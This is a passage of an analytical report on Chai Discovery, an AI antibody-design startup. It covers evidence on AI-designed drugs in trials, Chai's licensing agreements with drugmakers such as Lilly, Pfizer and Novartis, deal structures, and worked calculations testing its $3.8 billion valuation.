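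Earendil Labs has another antibody to TL1A, HXN-1001, which IntuitionLabs reported was entering Phase 2 in 2026. IntuitionLabs calls Earendil's discovery work AI-driven, but that doesn't show that a model designed HXN-1001 from scratch.

The only AI-related antibodies to have reached large numbers of patients came from screening. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a COVID-19 antibody from AbCellera and Lilly that received emergency authorisation in early 2022. AbCellera used fast screening and data analysis to find it in a recovered patient's blood sample, rather than designing it with a model.

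#### Failures and overall success rates

The failures are just as varied. Recursion picked REC-994, an old compound, partly by using software to analyse images of diseased cells. In a Phase 2 trial with 62 patients it appeared safe, but early signs of a benefit didn't last. BEN-2293, an ointment, didn't reduce itching or inflammation in a trial with 91 patients. Exscientia and Sumitomo announced DSP-1181 in 2020 as the first AI-designed molecule to enter trials, and dropped it after Phase 1.

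eWeek's *OpenAI-Backed Chai Discovery Lands $130M to Accelerate AI Molecule Design* says that AI-focused companies succeed in Phase 1 80% to 90% of the time, compared with 40% to 65% for conventional approaches. The first range matches a 2024 analysis by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, who counted 21 successes in 24 completed Phase 1 trials. In Phase 2 they counted 4 in 10. That happens to be the 40% in the example above, but ten trials are far too few to establish an improvement. With a true success rate of 30%, at least 4 of 10 would succeed about a third of the time. The Phase 1 result is more convincing, although it may partly reflect familiar targets and repurposed compounds whose safety researchers already knew something about.

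### Is finding a binder the bottleneck?

Lilly is a Chai customer, but its chief executive, David Ricks, has played down how much a good protein model can do. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he called predicting a protein's structure "one maybe 1,000th" of the kinds of problems in drug discovery.

The main objection to Chai's approach is that most drugs fail because acting on their target doesn't help patients with the disease, and even a perfect antibody can't fix that. TIGIT, for example, restrains immune cells in much the same way as PD-1, the target of Keytruda. Roche, Merck and GSK had no trouble finding antibodies that bind TIGIT, but all three gave up on them in 2024 or 2025 after disappointing trials in cancer patients.

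Data on failed trials broadly support the objection. Richard Harrison reviewed Phase 2 and Phase 3 failures from 2013 to 2015 and found that, of those with a known cause, 52% were due to a lack of efficacy and 24% to safety problems. But a drug can lack efficacy even when the hypothesis is right, because the dose was too low, the molecule too weak or the patients badly chosen.

Jack Scannell, who studies productivity in drug research, has developed this argument the furthest. In 2012 he and his colleagues pointed out that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though many individual steps had become far cheaper. In a 2016 paper, Scannell and Jim Bosley offered an explanation based on predictive validity, or how well laboratory and animal test results match what happens in patients. They calculated that raising the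 correlation between test results and patient outcomes by 0.1 can matter as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

A simplified version of the calculation gives an idea of why. Suppose researchers test a number of candidates and take the one with the best score. If scores and benefits to patients both follow a bell curve, then on average

benefit of the chosen candidate = correlation × best score

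where both the benefit and the score are in standard deviations above the average candidate. The best of 100 random scores is about 2.5 on average, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2. At a correlation of 0.4, testing 100 candidates gives a benefit of 1.0, and testing 1,000 gives 1.3. Researchers could get the same 1.3 from only 100 candidates if the correlation rose to 0.52. So a poor disease model wastes most of the advantage of having more molecules to test.

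#### The founders' reply

Meier accepts that a project can fail because its hypothesis was wrong, but he argues that faster design lets researchers test more hypotheses. He told Sequoia Capital that speed and difficulty "converge", because a hard target becomes easier if scientists can get through ideas faster. He also expects that laboratories may run more experiments, since each one will be more worthwhile.

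This works well for hypotheses that researchers can settle in the lab, such as whether blocking a receptor stops a cell from releasing a certain protein, but less well for finding out whether patients improve. By the averages above, getting from the start of a nine-month search to a Phase 2 result takes about eight years. Cutting the search to nine days reduces this to a little over seven. Each extra candidate that enters Phase 1 also adds about $95 million in expected trial costs. Fast design therefore helps most when researchers can rule out bad ideas before trials, which depends on the predictive validity Scannell worries about.

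The founders also argue that better molecules will do better in trials. Meier said companies sometimes keep to their timelines by putting a molecule into trials when it is only about 80% of the way there, and a competitor beats it a year later. McPartlon said the aim should be to make the last drug in its class, one so good that nobody needs to improve on it.

Zasocitinib is strong evidence for this. It blocks the same enzyme as deucravacitinib, TYK2, yet it cleared the skin of more than twice as many patients. Takeda emphasises its selectivity for TYK2, although the trial can't separate the effect of selectivity from that of the dose. Antibodies for Alzheimer's disease are another example. Lilly's solanezumab, which binds single molecules of the protein amyloid-beta, failed in a Phase 3 trial with more than 2,100 patients in 2016. Lecanemab and donanemab, which bind clumped forms of the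 same protein, modestly slowed patients' decline and won US approval. Design models give researchers more control over what an antibody attaches to, but researchers still have to know which form or epitope to target.

The founders' last argument is about targets that screening couldn't reach, such as many GPCRs. An antibody to one of these could make a new treatment possible, which is worth far more than saving a few months on an old one. Meier also hopes that cheaper discovery will make drugs for rare diseases economical. But nobody has tested an antibody against such a previously unreachable target in patients, so the hypothesis that acting on it will treat the disease may be riskier than usual. Genetic evidence can reduce that risk. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease. Chai's models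 may be most useful for targets that have strong genetic evidence but no good binder.

Some people in the industry see money as the constraint. One person quoted by Fortune in 2025 blamed high interest rates for record-low biotech funding. If good candidates are already waiting for trial funding, designing more will mostly add to the number waiting.

On balance, the objection is right about the average drug. Better binders alone probably won't raise the Phase 2 success rate much. The founders have a stronger case for projects where the biology is well supported and the difficulty is in making the molecule.

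### When a Chai-designed drug could reach patients

Neither Chai nor any of its customers appears to have announced a trial of a Chai-designed molecule as of early December 2026. The first such trial will have to come from a drugmaker, which may not say what software it used. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Meier spoke of such trials as still to come, saying that someone might now design a molecule, decide to take it to trials and have it in patients a year later. He wondered whether dozens or hundreds of Chai molecules would be in people within a few years.

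Approval will take much longer. Diogo Rau, Lilly's chief information and digital officer, told Forbes in March 2026 that he didn't expect AI-designed medicines from the collaboration with Chai to reach the market until the "mid-2030s, if not late-2030s", as IntuitionLabs reports. Average development times give a similar estimate. Even if Chai's model had produced a finished antibody in January 2026, when Lilly announced the collaboration, a little over a year of manufacturing and animal studies and 10.5 years of trials and review would put approval in 2037.

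Rau was more optimistic in Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising*, where he predicted that an AI-discovered drug could reach the market by 2030. The two statements are compatible because the 2030 date could apply to a drug already in trials, such as zasocitinib or rentosertib. A Chai design would have to move unusually fast to come close. There is a precedent in Keytruda, an antibody that went from its first trial to US approval in under four years, helped by striking results in patients with advanced melanoma who had few other options.

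## How drugmakers pay for Chai's models

Chai sells access to its models, so it can earn money years before any molecule designed with them reaches the market. It offers platform licences, which let a drugmaker run the models in its own research, and custom models trained on one customer's private data. Chai hasn't published a price for either.

### What the customer gives and gets

A drugmaker with a platform licence runs the design model itself, then makes and tests the proteins. McPartlon told Sequoia Capital that although Chai's team includes AI researchers and protein designers, "our deliverable is some piece of software".

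The customer also provides data for a custom model. A large drugmaker has records from decades of antibody projects, including records of antibodies that didn't bind, formed clumps or were hard to produce in cells. Companies rarely publish such failures, so a model trained only on public data has few examples to learn from. If a customer has measured the viscosity of 2,000 antibodies, for example, a model trained on those results could flag new designs likely to be too thick to inject.

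Chai Discovery's announcement of its agreement with Eli Lilly describes a model trained on "large-scale proprietary Lilly data" and adapted to how Lilly's scientists work, but doesn't explain the training method. Developers usually continue training a general model on the private data, which takes much less data than training one from scratch.

Chai has not announced who owns the resulting molecules. The customer almost certainly does, or at least has exclusive rights to them, because no drugmaker would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials of a molecule that someone else controls. But a customer that owns a molecule can still owe Chai a payment when the molecule enters trials. US patent law also accepts only people as inventors, so a contract has to settle who owns a molecule that one of Chai's scientists helped design.

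Only Lilly may use the model trained on Lilly's data, but the announcement doesn't specify whether Chai may also use that data to improve its general models. Lilly has a strong reason to forbid this, since Pfizer and Novartis use those models too. Chai could still keep what it learns about training methods without keeping any data.

Chai also has a smaller agreement involving TuneLab, a Lilly programme that gives biotech companies access to models trained on Lilly's research data. In June 2026 Chai announced that selected TuneLab companies could try its miniprotein design tools for free. They can generate designs on a computer, but they need a paid "deployment license" for further preclinical optimisation or testing. Chai's contracts with large drugmakers may or may not divide the rights in the same way.

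### Conditions on use

Chai's only detailed published rules are in its September 2024 acceptable use policy, which covers Chai-1 and the company's web portal (Chai Discovery, 2024). The policy prohibits illegal and malicious uses, including attempts to get around safety filters and instructions for making illegal articles. Chai can suspend or end the access of anyone who breaks the rules. The policy doesn't specifically mention toxins, pathogens or biological weapons.

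Much of the policy protects Chai's business. Users may not train other protein design tools on the model's outputs, and portal users may not use the outputs to compare Chai's service with other technology. If the drugmakers' contracts also restrict such comparisons, that could be one reason customers haven't published any.

The misuse rules do little to restrict the use of the downloadable version of Chai-1. Its current licence, Apache 2.0, doesn't limit what people use the model for, and Chai can't switch off a copy someone has downloaded. Chai has more control over Chai-2 and Chai-3 because it chooses who gets access. It hasn't published the misuse terms in its contracts for these models or said whether it screens the targets customers enter.

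### The agreements so far

By December 2026, Chai had agreements with eight drugmakers. None of the prices appears to be public.

| Announced | Customer | What the agreement covers | Before or after the Series C |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Eli Lilly | Platform for multiple targets; exclusive custom model | Before |
| June 2026 | Lilly TuneLab | Free trial of miniprotein design for selected biotechs | Before |
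| June 2026 | Pfizer | Platform, early access to Chai-3, custom model | Before |
| July 2026 | Novartis | Latest models, including Chai-3, for multiple targets | The day before |
| July 2026 | argenx | Early access to the platform for de novo antibodies | Same week |
| August 2026 | Bristol Myers Squibb | Folding and design models across its portfolio | After |
| October 2026 | GSK | Collaboration following GSK's laboratory test | After |
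| By December 2026 | Roche | Not public | Probably after |
| December 2026 | Gilead | Not public | After |

#### Before the round

Lilly signed first, and Pfizer followed about five months later. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Pfizer Licenses Chai Discovery’s AI Platform for Drug Research* describes a licence to use the platform throughout Pfizer's drug discovery work, with a custom model built on Pfizer's data. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms, according to The Pharma Letter's *Pfizer signs AI drug discovery license with Chai Discovery* (2026). Chai board member Mikael Dolsten's contacts at Pfizer may have helped bring about the deal, though neither company has suggested this.

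Novartis took longer to commit. According to Chai Discovery's announcement, the companies did more than a year of technical work together, during which Novartis got early access to a new folding model. Fiona Marshall, Novartis's head of biomedical research, said the collaboration would help with difficult targets, according to Scientist Live's *Chai Discovery and Novartis partner to advance AI-driven antibody discovery*. The Pharma Letter's *Chai Discovery expands AI antibody work with Novartis* (2026) reported that the companies disclosed neither the price nor the diseases involved.

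The argenx agreement came in the same week as the round, according to Dina (2026), in *Chai Discovery raises $400M as AI drug discovery booms*. argenx is much smaller than the other customers, but it specialises in antibodies and is already well known for finding them by immunising llamas. The agreement gives it access to Chai's platform for designing antibodies from scratch, according to Chai Discovery's announcement. argenx probably wants the model for targets where immunising llamas doesn't work, or wants to find out how good the model is.

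Investors explained the Series C by pointing to drugmakers' use of Chai's models. Fierce Biotech listed three such customers at the time: Lilly, Pfizer and Novartis. The investors may have known about others privately. GSK had started its laboratory test in February, and in June Chai said it was in talks with more than 15 drugmakers, as 华尔街见闻 reports.

#### After the round

Chai Discovery (2026) announced the Bristol Myers Squibb agreement on 20 August. Bristol Myers Squibb wants to build what the announcement calls a "continuously learning discovery system", which presumably means that its laboratory results will feed back into the models. 华尔街见闻 describes a progression from a custom model for Lilly to a licence for Pfizer and finally integration into Bristol Myers Squibb's research. The difference may be mostly in how the deals are described, since Pfizer also gets a custom model, and a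 model trained on a company's own data and built around its procedures is already closely integrated.

The GSK collaboration followed on 9 October. Most recently, *After ‘dropping a bomb’ in AI drug development space* (Gibney, 2026), a Fierce Biotech report of 8 December, added Gilead to the list and named Roche among the large drugmakers that took up Chai's models in 2026. 华尔街见闻 didn't include Roche among the six customers it counted in October, so Roche's agreement probably became public after that.

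Chai's customer list is impressive for such a young company, but it is a poor guide to revenue. A six-month trial on three targets and a company-wide licence would each add one name to the table. The announcements omit the length of the contracts, the number of targets and the conditions for renewal.

### Three ways to earn money from drug design

A company with a good design model can charge for its use, share in the proceeds from drugs that customers develop, or develop drugs itself, and this choice determines who pays when a trial fails.

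| | Who pays for failed trials | Who gains from a successful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fees | The customer | The customer; the designer may get a renewal or a higher fee |
| Upfront payment, milestones and royalties | Mostly the customer; the designer loses its later payments | Both |
| Own pipeline | The designer and its investors | The designer, unless it sells the drug |

Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, signed its first two agreements in January 2024. Both tied part of its payment to the success of its customers' drugs. Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion in milestones, which are payments due when a drug reaches agreed points, such as its first trial or approval. Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million upfront and up to $1.2 billion in milestones. Both companies also promised royalties, a percentage of any sales. The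 agreements covered small molecules, not antibodies.

Several of Chai's customers have signed similar agreements with other companies. In September 2026, Roche's Genentech agreed to a deal with Earendil Labs for antibodies that bind two targets. Taylor (2026), in *Roche's Genentech inks $1.5B bispecific pact with fast-rising Earendil*, put the deal at $1.5 billion. Only $55 million of that is upfront, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Roche's Genentech Pays $55M Upfront for Earendil's AI-Designed Bispecifics* (2026). Earendil will handle the early trials and Genentech the later, more expensive ones, so Earendil also carries some of the clinical risk.

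Gilead agreed on 2 December to pay Genesis Molecular AI $25 million upfront and up to $1.3 billion in milestones when the companies added two targets to their collaboration, according to 新浪网's *13亿美元里程碑！Gilead扩大AI制药合作* (2026). Bristol Myers Squibb has promised VantAI up to $674 million in milestones, plus royalties, for molecular glues, which are small molecules that make two proteins stick together.

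| Designer and customer | Upfront | Possible milestones | Upfront share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic and Lilly | $45 million | $1.7 billion | 3% |
| Isomorphic and Novartis | $37.5 million | $1.2 billion | 3% |
| Earendil and Genentech | $55 million | $1.5 billion | 4% |
| Genesis and Gilead | $25 million | $1.3 billion | 2% |

Companies like to announce the total, but they rarely collect most of it. Take an invented agreement for one antibody project that is just starting. By the success rates for each stage of drug development, it has a 35% chance of entering trials and a 2.8% chance of approval. Assume that an approved drug sells $1 billion a year for ten years, and that it has an even chance of meeting its sales targets:

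| Event | Payment to the designer | Chance | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug enters Phase 1 | $10 million | 35% | $3.5 million |
| The drug enters Phase 3 | $40 million | 5.3% | $2.1 million |
| Regulators approve it | $150 million | 2.8% | $4.2 million |
| Sales reach agreed targets | $400 million | 1.4% | $5.6 million |
| Royalties of 5% | $500 million | 2.8% | $13.9 million |
| Total | $1.1 billion | | $29.3 million |

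The agreement is nominally worth $1.1 billion, but it would pay $29 million on average, most of it more than a decade later. If the designer values a payment 10% less for each year it has to wait, the $29 million is worth about $8 million today. Antibodies do better in trials than the average drug, which could raise this figure, perhaps by half. Even so, a designer that could charge an upfront fee of $10 million or $15 million would do about as well.

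The designer does give up a share of the revenue from a rare, enormous success. Keytruda sold about $29.5 billion in 2024, so a 5% royalty on those sales would bring in almost $1.5 billion a year. A licence fee set before the project began would be the same whether the drug sold as well as Keytruda or failed in Phase 1.

Chai hasn't ruled out milestones or royalties in its contracts. But its announcements don't advertise any, and small companies that could earn a billion dollars in milestones nearly always advertise them. Fees therefore probably make up most or all of what the customers have agreed to pay.

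Insilico develops its own drugs, so it can sell them as well as software. *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI* reports that it has used AI to develop 28 drug candidates, about half of them in trials. According to the article, Lilly licensed Insilico's software in 2023, agreed to a $100 million research collaboration in November 2025, and then paid $115 million upfront for exclusive rights to drugs that Insilico hadn't yet tested in people. Milestone payments could bring the total for that last agreement to $2.75 billion. Lilly promised far more for drug candidates than for research help, but Insilico first had to pay to develop them, along with others that it didn't sell.

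### Why Chai has no drugs of its own

When Chai-2 came out in June 2025, Chai was deliberately keeping open the choice between selling access to its models and developing drugs itself, according to TBPN Digest's (2025) summary of an interview with Meier. By 2026 the founders said they aimed to equip the drug industry rather than compete with it.

One reason for this is trust. A drugmaker that uses Chai's platform may reveal which targets it is working on, and one that orders a custom model hands over some of its most valuable data. Either would have good reason to hesitate if Chai were developing a rival drug for the same target.

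Trust can't be the whole explanation, because drugmakers often work with companies that develop their own drugs. Lilly kept buying from Insilico as Insilico's pipeline grew, and Isomorphic works on its own drug programmes alongside those for Lilly and Novartis. These companies can reassure customers by agreeing not to work on the same targets. Customers probably worry more about custom models, because they share data from many projects at once and can't easily limit what the supplier learns.

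Money is a simpler reason, since trials of one or two drugs could use up the whole Series C and leave nothing for the models. A drug developer also has to hire specialists in trials, manufacturing and regulation, which would greatly change a company of about 40 people.

The founders also want to test the models on many targets. A company developing three drugs has to focus its lab work on three targets, even if it learns little from them about where the model fails. Meier told Sequoia Capital that the antibody engineer Andy Yeung had probably run more antibody projects in a couple of months at Chai than in his whole previous career. Meier also wanted to avoid the close ties to an in-house laboratory that were common among earlier AI biotechs. Hui reports that he preferred a "portable AI platform", which customers can use with their own equipment and procedures.

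How much Chai learns from its customers depends on the contracts. If Lilly and Pfizer test hundreds of designs but keep the results to themselves, Chai can't use those results to improve its general models. It would have to rely on its own experiments, as it would if it were developing its own drugs, though it could spread them across more targets. Even the right to learn from anonymous counts of which designs succeeded could be worth more to Chai than a somewhat higher fee.

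If Chai had its own drug pipeline and one of its antibodies did well in a trial, it could publish the result and use it to win customers. For now, it has to wait for a customer to run a successful trial and publish the result.

### Will drugmakers pay enough for software?

Many people in the industry doubt that selling software to drugmakers can become a large business. 华尔街见闻 summarises the usual view, which is that such a company can survive, but drugmakers will pay only a limited amount for software, and the large profits come from owning a share of the drugs. There are only a few dozen large drugmakers, so a supplier can't make up for low prices by selling to millions of customers. A supplier also has difficulty proving that its software contributed much to a successful drug when hundreds of people at the drugmaker worked on that drug for ten years.

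Meier answers that AI now creates far more value in drug discovery than older software did, and that this will overturn assumptions about what drugmakers will pay. This is plausible, but it depends on the kind of value. The discovery and optimisation stage costs about $14 million per candidate. If Chai's model halves that cost, the drugmaker saves $7 million and benefits only if the project's fee is lower than that. Reaching the market several months sooner adds value, but only for the few candidates that get there.

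When no other method can find an antibody for a target, Chai can charge based on what the drug might earn, not just what the search would have cost. Its results on difficult targets are therefore very important commercially, although it hasn't published a success rate for them.

Drugmakers have recently paid large sums for AI without getting rights to a finished drug. GSK agreed to a $110 million collaboration with Relation Therapeutics to generate human cell data and train models on it (Latham & Watkins, *Latham Advises GSK on US$110 Million Research Collaboration With Relation Therapeutics*, 2026). It also committed $50 million upfront in a five-year agreement with Noetik, whose models simulate how cells behave in tumours. These agreements show that the old limit on prices has at least loosened, though they are not quite software licences, since the Relation agreement also pays for a great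 deal of laboratory work.

Competition could keep prices down even if the models are very valuable. A drugmaker can send the same target to Chai and Nabla, or have its own scientists try a free system such as RFantibody, and then bargain with whichever supplier it prefers. Custom models may be Chai's best protection. Once a drugmaker has spent a year preparing its data and adapting its research to one model, switching means repeating much of that work, so a rival's model would have to be clearly better to justify it.

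## What a $3.8 billion price assumes

Chai hasn't disclosed its revenue, so outsiders can't compare its valuation with its sales. The only public clue comes from Hui, who puts Lilly's annual access fee in the "mid-eight figures", or roughly $40 million to $60 million. Hui doesn't name a source, and neither company has confirmed the figure.

That would be a very high fee for drug design software. Schrödinger, the closest listed seller of such software, had only eight customers paying $5 million a year or more in 2024, according to its annual report. More recently, GSK paid Noetik $50 million upfront for a five-year agreement, or $10 million a year, not counting a subscription that HEAL Security also reports. A multi-year total is easy to mistake for an annual fee. If that happened with Lilly, the real fee might also be closer to $10 million a year.

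Three large drugmakers had announced agreements with Chai by the time of the Series C. If each paid $50 million a year, Chai had annual revenue of $150 million, and the $3.8 billion valuation was about 25 times revenue. If each paid $10 million, revenue was $30 million and the valuation was about 127 times revenue.

### Working back from a target return

Investors can test a price like this by working backwards from the day they expect to sell, usually in a takeover or after a stock market listing:

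required future value = price paid × target return ÷ share kept after later dilution

The price paid is the $3.8 billion valuation. Dilution matters because Chai will probably sell more shares before then. The Series C investors paid $400 million for 10.5% of the company. If later rounds dilute them by 20%, they will own 8.4%. To triple their money, that 8.4% has to be worth $1.2 billion, so the whole company has to be worth

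$3.8 billion × 3 ÷ 0.80 = $14.25 billion

If buyers then value Chai at ten times its annual revenue, it needs revenue of about $1.4 billion a year. With 20 large customers, that is about $71 million from each.

These inputs are illustrative, and neither Chai nor its investors have published their own. Tripling the money means a return of 17% a year over seven years, or 25% over five. Selling 10.5% of the company in each of two more rounds would cause the 20% dilution. Twenty customers is plausible, since Chai had eight by December 2026 and said in June that it was talking to more than 15 others.

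The target return and the revenue multiple are the hardest inputs to choose. Here is the annual revenue Chai would need under different assumptions, keeping dilution at 20%:

| Target return | Required value | Revenue needed at 5 times revenue | At 10 times | At 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $9.5 billion | $1.9 billion | $950 million | $475 million |
| 3 times | $14.3 billion | $2.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $713 million |
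| 5 times | $23.8 billion | $4.8 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion |

The required revenue varies tenfold across the table. Spread over 20 customers, it ranges from $24 million to $238 million each.

A threefold return also leaves out the chance of failure. If investors think there is an even chance that their shares will end up worthless, they need a sixfold return if the company succeeds to triple their money on average. The company would then have to be worth $28.5 billion.

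To reach $1.4 billion in seven years, Chai would have to grow 38% a year if it starts from $150 million, or 74% a year if it starts from $30 million.

### How Schrödinger compares

Schrödinger had a market value of $2.46 billion on 10 November 2026, according to *60,036 Shares of Schrodinger, Inc. $SDGR Bought by Calamos Advisors LLC* (Rich, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $64.5 million, up 18.7% on a year earlier. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $258 million, and its market value was 9.5 times that.

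For most of the year, Schrödinger's own multiple was much lower than the ten that this seems to support. In April, Hui put its market value at about $870 million, roughly 3.4 times its 2025 revenue. On 5 August, three weeks after Chai's round, its shares closed at $16.40, according to FinancialContent's *Schrodinger, Inc*. Google lists 73.8 million shares, so the company was worth $1.2 billion. Sanders (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $58.9 million in *Schrodinger (NASDAQ:SDGR) Issues Earnings Results*, which put the company's value at about five times its annualized revenue.

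Schrödinger's revenue grew by less than a fifth over the year, while the multiple of revenue investors would pay for the company nearly tripled between April and November. Chai's investors are exposed to the same swings. At Schrödinger's April multiple, Chai would need $4.2 billion in revenue to be worth $14.25 billion.

Schrödinger is an imperfect comparison for Chai. It had about $395 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, and it owns interests in several drugs. Both add to its market value, so investors are paying less than 9.5 times revenue for the software business. Software brought in $180 million of Schrödinger's $208 million in revenue in 2024, from more than 1,700 customers. Many of those are universities and small companies, so the average of about $100,000 per customer is a poor guide to what a large drugmaker pays.

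The gap in revenue is harder to dismiss. Schrödinger has been in business for more than three decades, and the $1.4 billion in the example is about five and a half times its current annual revenue. Certara, which sells software and services for predicting how drugs behave in the body, had third-quarter revenue of $94.9 million, up 4% (Rich, 2026, *Certara Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). Its software revenue grew by a double-digit percentage while services revenue declined. At their latest quarterly rates, the two companies together bring in about $640 million a year, less than half of what Chai would need.

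### What the market pays for antibody discovery

Investors value most listed companies that help drugmakers find molecules at far less than Chai:

| Company | Main business | Market value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai | Licenses design models | $3.8 billion (private round) | July 2026 |
| Schrödinger | Software, plus interests in drugs | $2.46 billion | November 2026 |
| Recursion | Own drugs and partnerships | About $2 billion | End of 2025 |
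| AbCellera | Antibody discovery and own drugs | About $1 billion | End of 2025 |
| Absci | AI antibody design and own drugs | $560 million | April 2026 |
| OmniAb | Animals that make human antibodies | $210 million | April 2026 |

The valuations are from different dates, and the older ones may be well out of date after the rise in Schrödinger's shares. Chai's figure also applies the price of preferred shares to the whole company, which slightly overstates its value.

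OmniAb shows why the number of customers can be a poor guide to revenue. Hui reports that it had 104 active partners and 399 active discovery programmes in January 2026. Its revenue in 2024 was only about $26 million, or roughly $250,000 per partner. Much of what it hopes to earn depends on its partners' drugs reaching the market.

Recursion has earned more from each partner. On its second-quarter earnings call, Recursion (2026) said partnerships had brought in more than $500 million to date. That is a large sum for AI drug discovery, but in the example Chai would have to earn nearly three times that total every year.

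AbCellera was once worth as much as Chai would need to be. It was worth around $16 billion after its first day on the stock market in December 2020, when it was collecting royalties on its COVID-19 antibody. Its revenue reached $485 million in 2022, then fell to $38 million in 2023, when demand for the antibodies collapsed. Investors who bought at the end of that first day had lost more than 90% by the end of 2025. One successful drug can transform a discovery company's revenue, but AbCellera's investors had priced the company as if there would be many more.

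### What could raise revenue per customer

A drugmaker that uses Chai on many projects can afford a much higher fee. Hui estimates that a conventional screening campaign costs $500,000 to $2 million and takes five to ten people one to three months. A fee of $71 million works out to $7.1 million per project at ten antibody projects a year, far more than screening costs, and $1.4 million at 50 projects, which is within Hui's range. Few drugmakers start 50 antibody projects in a year, so savings on screening alone probably can't justify the fee.

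McPartlon has a different justification. On the Latent Space podcast, he agreed with the host that the improvement in the models is "not an efficiency argument", because they make molecules that were previously out of reach. If one of those molecules becomes a successful drug, a $71 million fee is cheap. The fee is also small for a large drugmaker. It would have been about 0.6% of the roughly $11 billion Lilly spent on research and development in 2024.

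The valuation then depends on whether scientists keep using the software. Meier told Sequoia Capital that the models are "not just sitting on a shelf" and that customers use them on real drug programmes. Neither Chai nor its customers have published the number of programmes.

Custom models could raise the fee and make customers less likely to leave, but they also cost more to support. Hui warns of a "services trap", in which Chai needs a separate engineering team for each large customer and gradually becomes a contract research company. The problem is worse if the fee is small. If a custom model needs five engineers at $1 million each, which is a high estimate, they would take up 7% of a $71 million fee but half of a $10 million fee. The engineers would also have less time for the general model that all the other customers pay for.

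Royalties could be worth more than either, but they would arrive late. Hui puts the typical royalty at 0.5% to 5% of a drug's sales, or $5 million to $50 million a year for a drug selling $1 billion. To earn $1.4 billion a year from a 2% royalty, Chai would need its customers to sell about $71 billion of Chai-designed antibodies annually. Worldwide sales of all monoclonal antibodies were about $288 billion in 2024. Lilly doesn't expect medicines from its collaboration with Chai before the mid-2030s, so an investor who wants to sell within seven years can't count on royalties. A buyer might pay for future royalties in advance if some of the antibodies had done well in trials.

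Drugmakers do agree to royalties when they buy molecules. Lilly's purchase of rights to Insilico's drug candidates includes tiered royalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026). A company that supplies only software has much less to bargain with.

### What could lower it

Chai's customers already use other suppliers, so signing with Chai doesn't mean that a drugmaker has chosen it over its competitors. Pfizer signed a multi-year agreement with Boltz, which makes a family of open models, in January 2026, five months before its licence from Chai. Hui reports that Boltz will build exclusive models for Pfizer, including ones for designing biologics, the class of drugs that includes antibodies. Bristol Myers Squibb has worked with Nabla since at least 2024, and Lilly and Novartis both have agreements with Isomorphic.

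A technical lead may also be hard to keep. Most developers train on the same public data, which includes only about 10,000 antibody structures by Hui's count. A former Absci director told Hui, "There's no moat you get from the training set", and expected some developer to claim a superior new model every six months. An advantage in algorithms or computing power can last a while, but a well-funded competitor can copy much of it.

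Schrödinger is also moving closer to Chai's business. Morningstar's *Schrodinger Inc Ordinary Shares SDGR* lists the company's announcement that it has acquired ENPICOM to build a biologics discovery platform. Schrödinger already has contracts with many of the drugmakers Chai wants to sell to, so it can add antibody tools to software their chemists use every day.

Drugmakers may decide to do more of the work themselves. They have private data and can train an open model on it without showing it to a supplier. Lilly is developing a new version of TuneLab and has picked Tamarind Bio to host it, according to GEN's *Pharma Races to Scale AI as Billions Flow into Drug Discovery*. This doesn't replace Chai today, but a company that trains and distributes its own models is well placed to judge what Chai's are worth and to negotiate.

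If several models become good enough for most targets, antibody design could become a cheap commodity. Suppose a typical fee starts at $50 million and competition cuts it by 20% a year. After seven years the fee would be about $10.5 million, and Chai would need 136 customers to bring in $1.4 billion, which is more than the number of large drugmakers. Lower prices would bring in smaller biotech companies, but most of them have only a few projects.

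### The investors' case

Everyone who has argued for the price in detail owns shares in Chai. Index Ventures, which led the Series C, calls biology "one of the largest and most consequential markets AI has yet to touch" and points to how quickly large drugmakers have signed up. Index partner Nina Achadjian said the founders "aren't building toward real-world deployment, they're already there", IntuitionLabs reports.

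Annie Lamont of Oak HC/FT, which co-led the Series B, told Forbes that Chai was "winning the commercialization war". She had evaluated AI drug discovery companies for a decade before backing this one, so her judgement deserves some weight. But Oak's Series B shares were worth 2.6 times as much after the Series C, and the next round will go better if other investors agree with her.

Meier calls licensing a "much more scalable business" than developing drugs. Better models attract more customers, whose fees pay for better models. Meier also argues that large drugmakers have to keep buying, because patents expire and a company worth a trillion dollars, like Lilly, needs new blockbusters to keep that valuation. Dent told Oak HC/FT that Chai's agreements look more like "large software partnerships" than typical pharmaceutical deals. If that is right, stock market investors may eventually value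 Chai like a fast-growing software company.

The speed of adoption is the best evidence for this view. Chai went from one announced drugmaker to eight within a year, and several tested the designs or worked with the company before signing. A multiple of 20 would be reasonable for a company still growing at that rate, and at that multiple a threefold return requires only $36 million from each of 20 customers.

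### The sceptics' case

Hui makes the fullest case against the business model, arguing that companies selling discovery tools have rarely captured much of the value of the drugs they helped find. Hui's firm, Contrary, is a registered investment adviser whose clients may take positions for or against the companies it covers, so it isn't necessarily neutral either.

The main example is zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill that Nimbus discovered with Schrödinger's software. Takeda paid $4 billion for it in 2023, and Schrödinger received $147.3 million, or 3.7%, because it had co-founded Nimbus and owned part of it. A supplier with an ordinary software licence would have received only its fee. But $147 million from one project is about two years of fees at the level in the example, and Schrödinger didn't have to pay for the trials.

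Recursion and Generate:Biomedicines both first emphasised their technology and later put more effort into their own drugs. Hui thinks Chai might have to do the same if licensing doesn't earn enough. It would then need $100 million to $200 million per drug, by Hui's estimate, and would risk losing its customers' trust. Hui wrote this in April 2026, when Chai was valued at $1.3 billion.

The Next Web sees the price as a test of whether faith in designed medicines survives the first wave of clinical failures. Chai's first test is more likely to be whether drugmakers renew their contracts. They will have to decide long before a Chai-designed antibody finishes a Phase 2 trial, and they will probably judge by how many useful molecules their scientists got.

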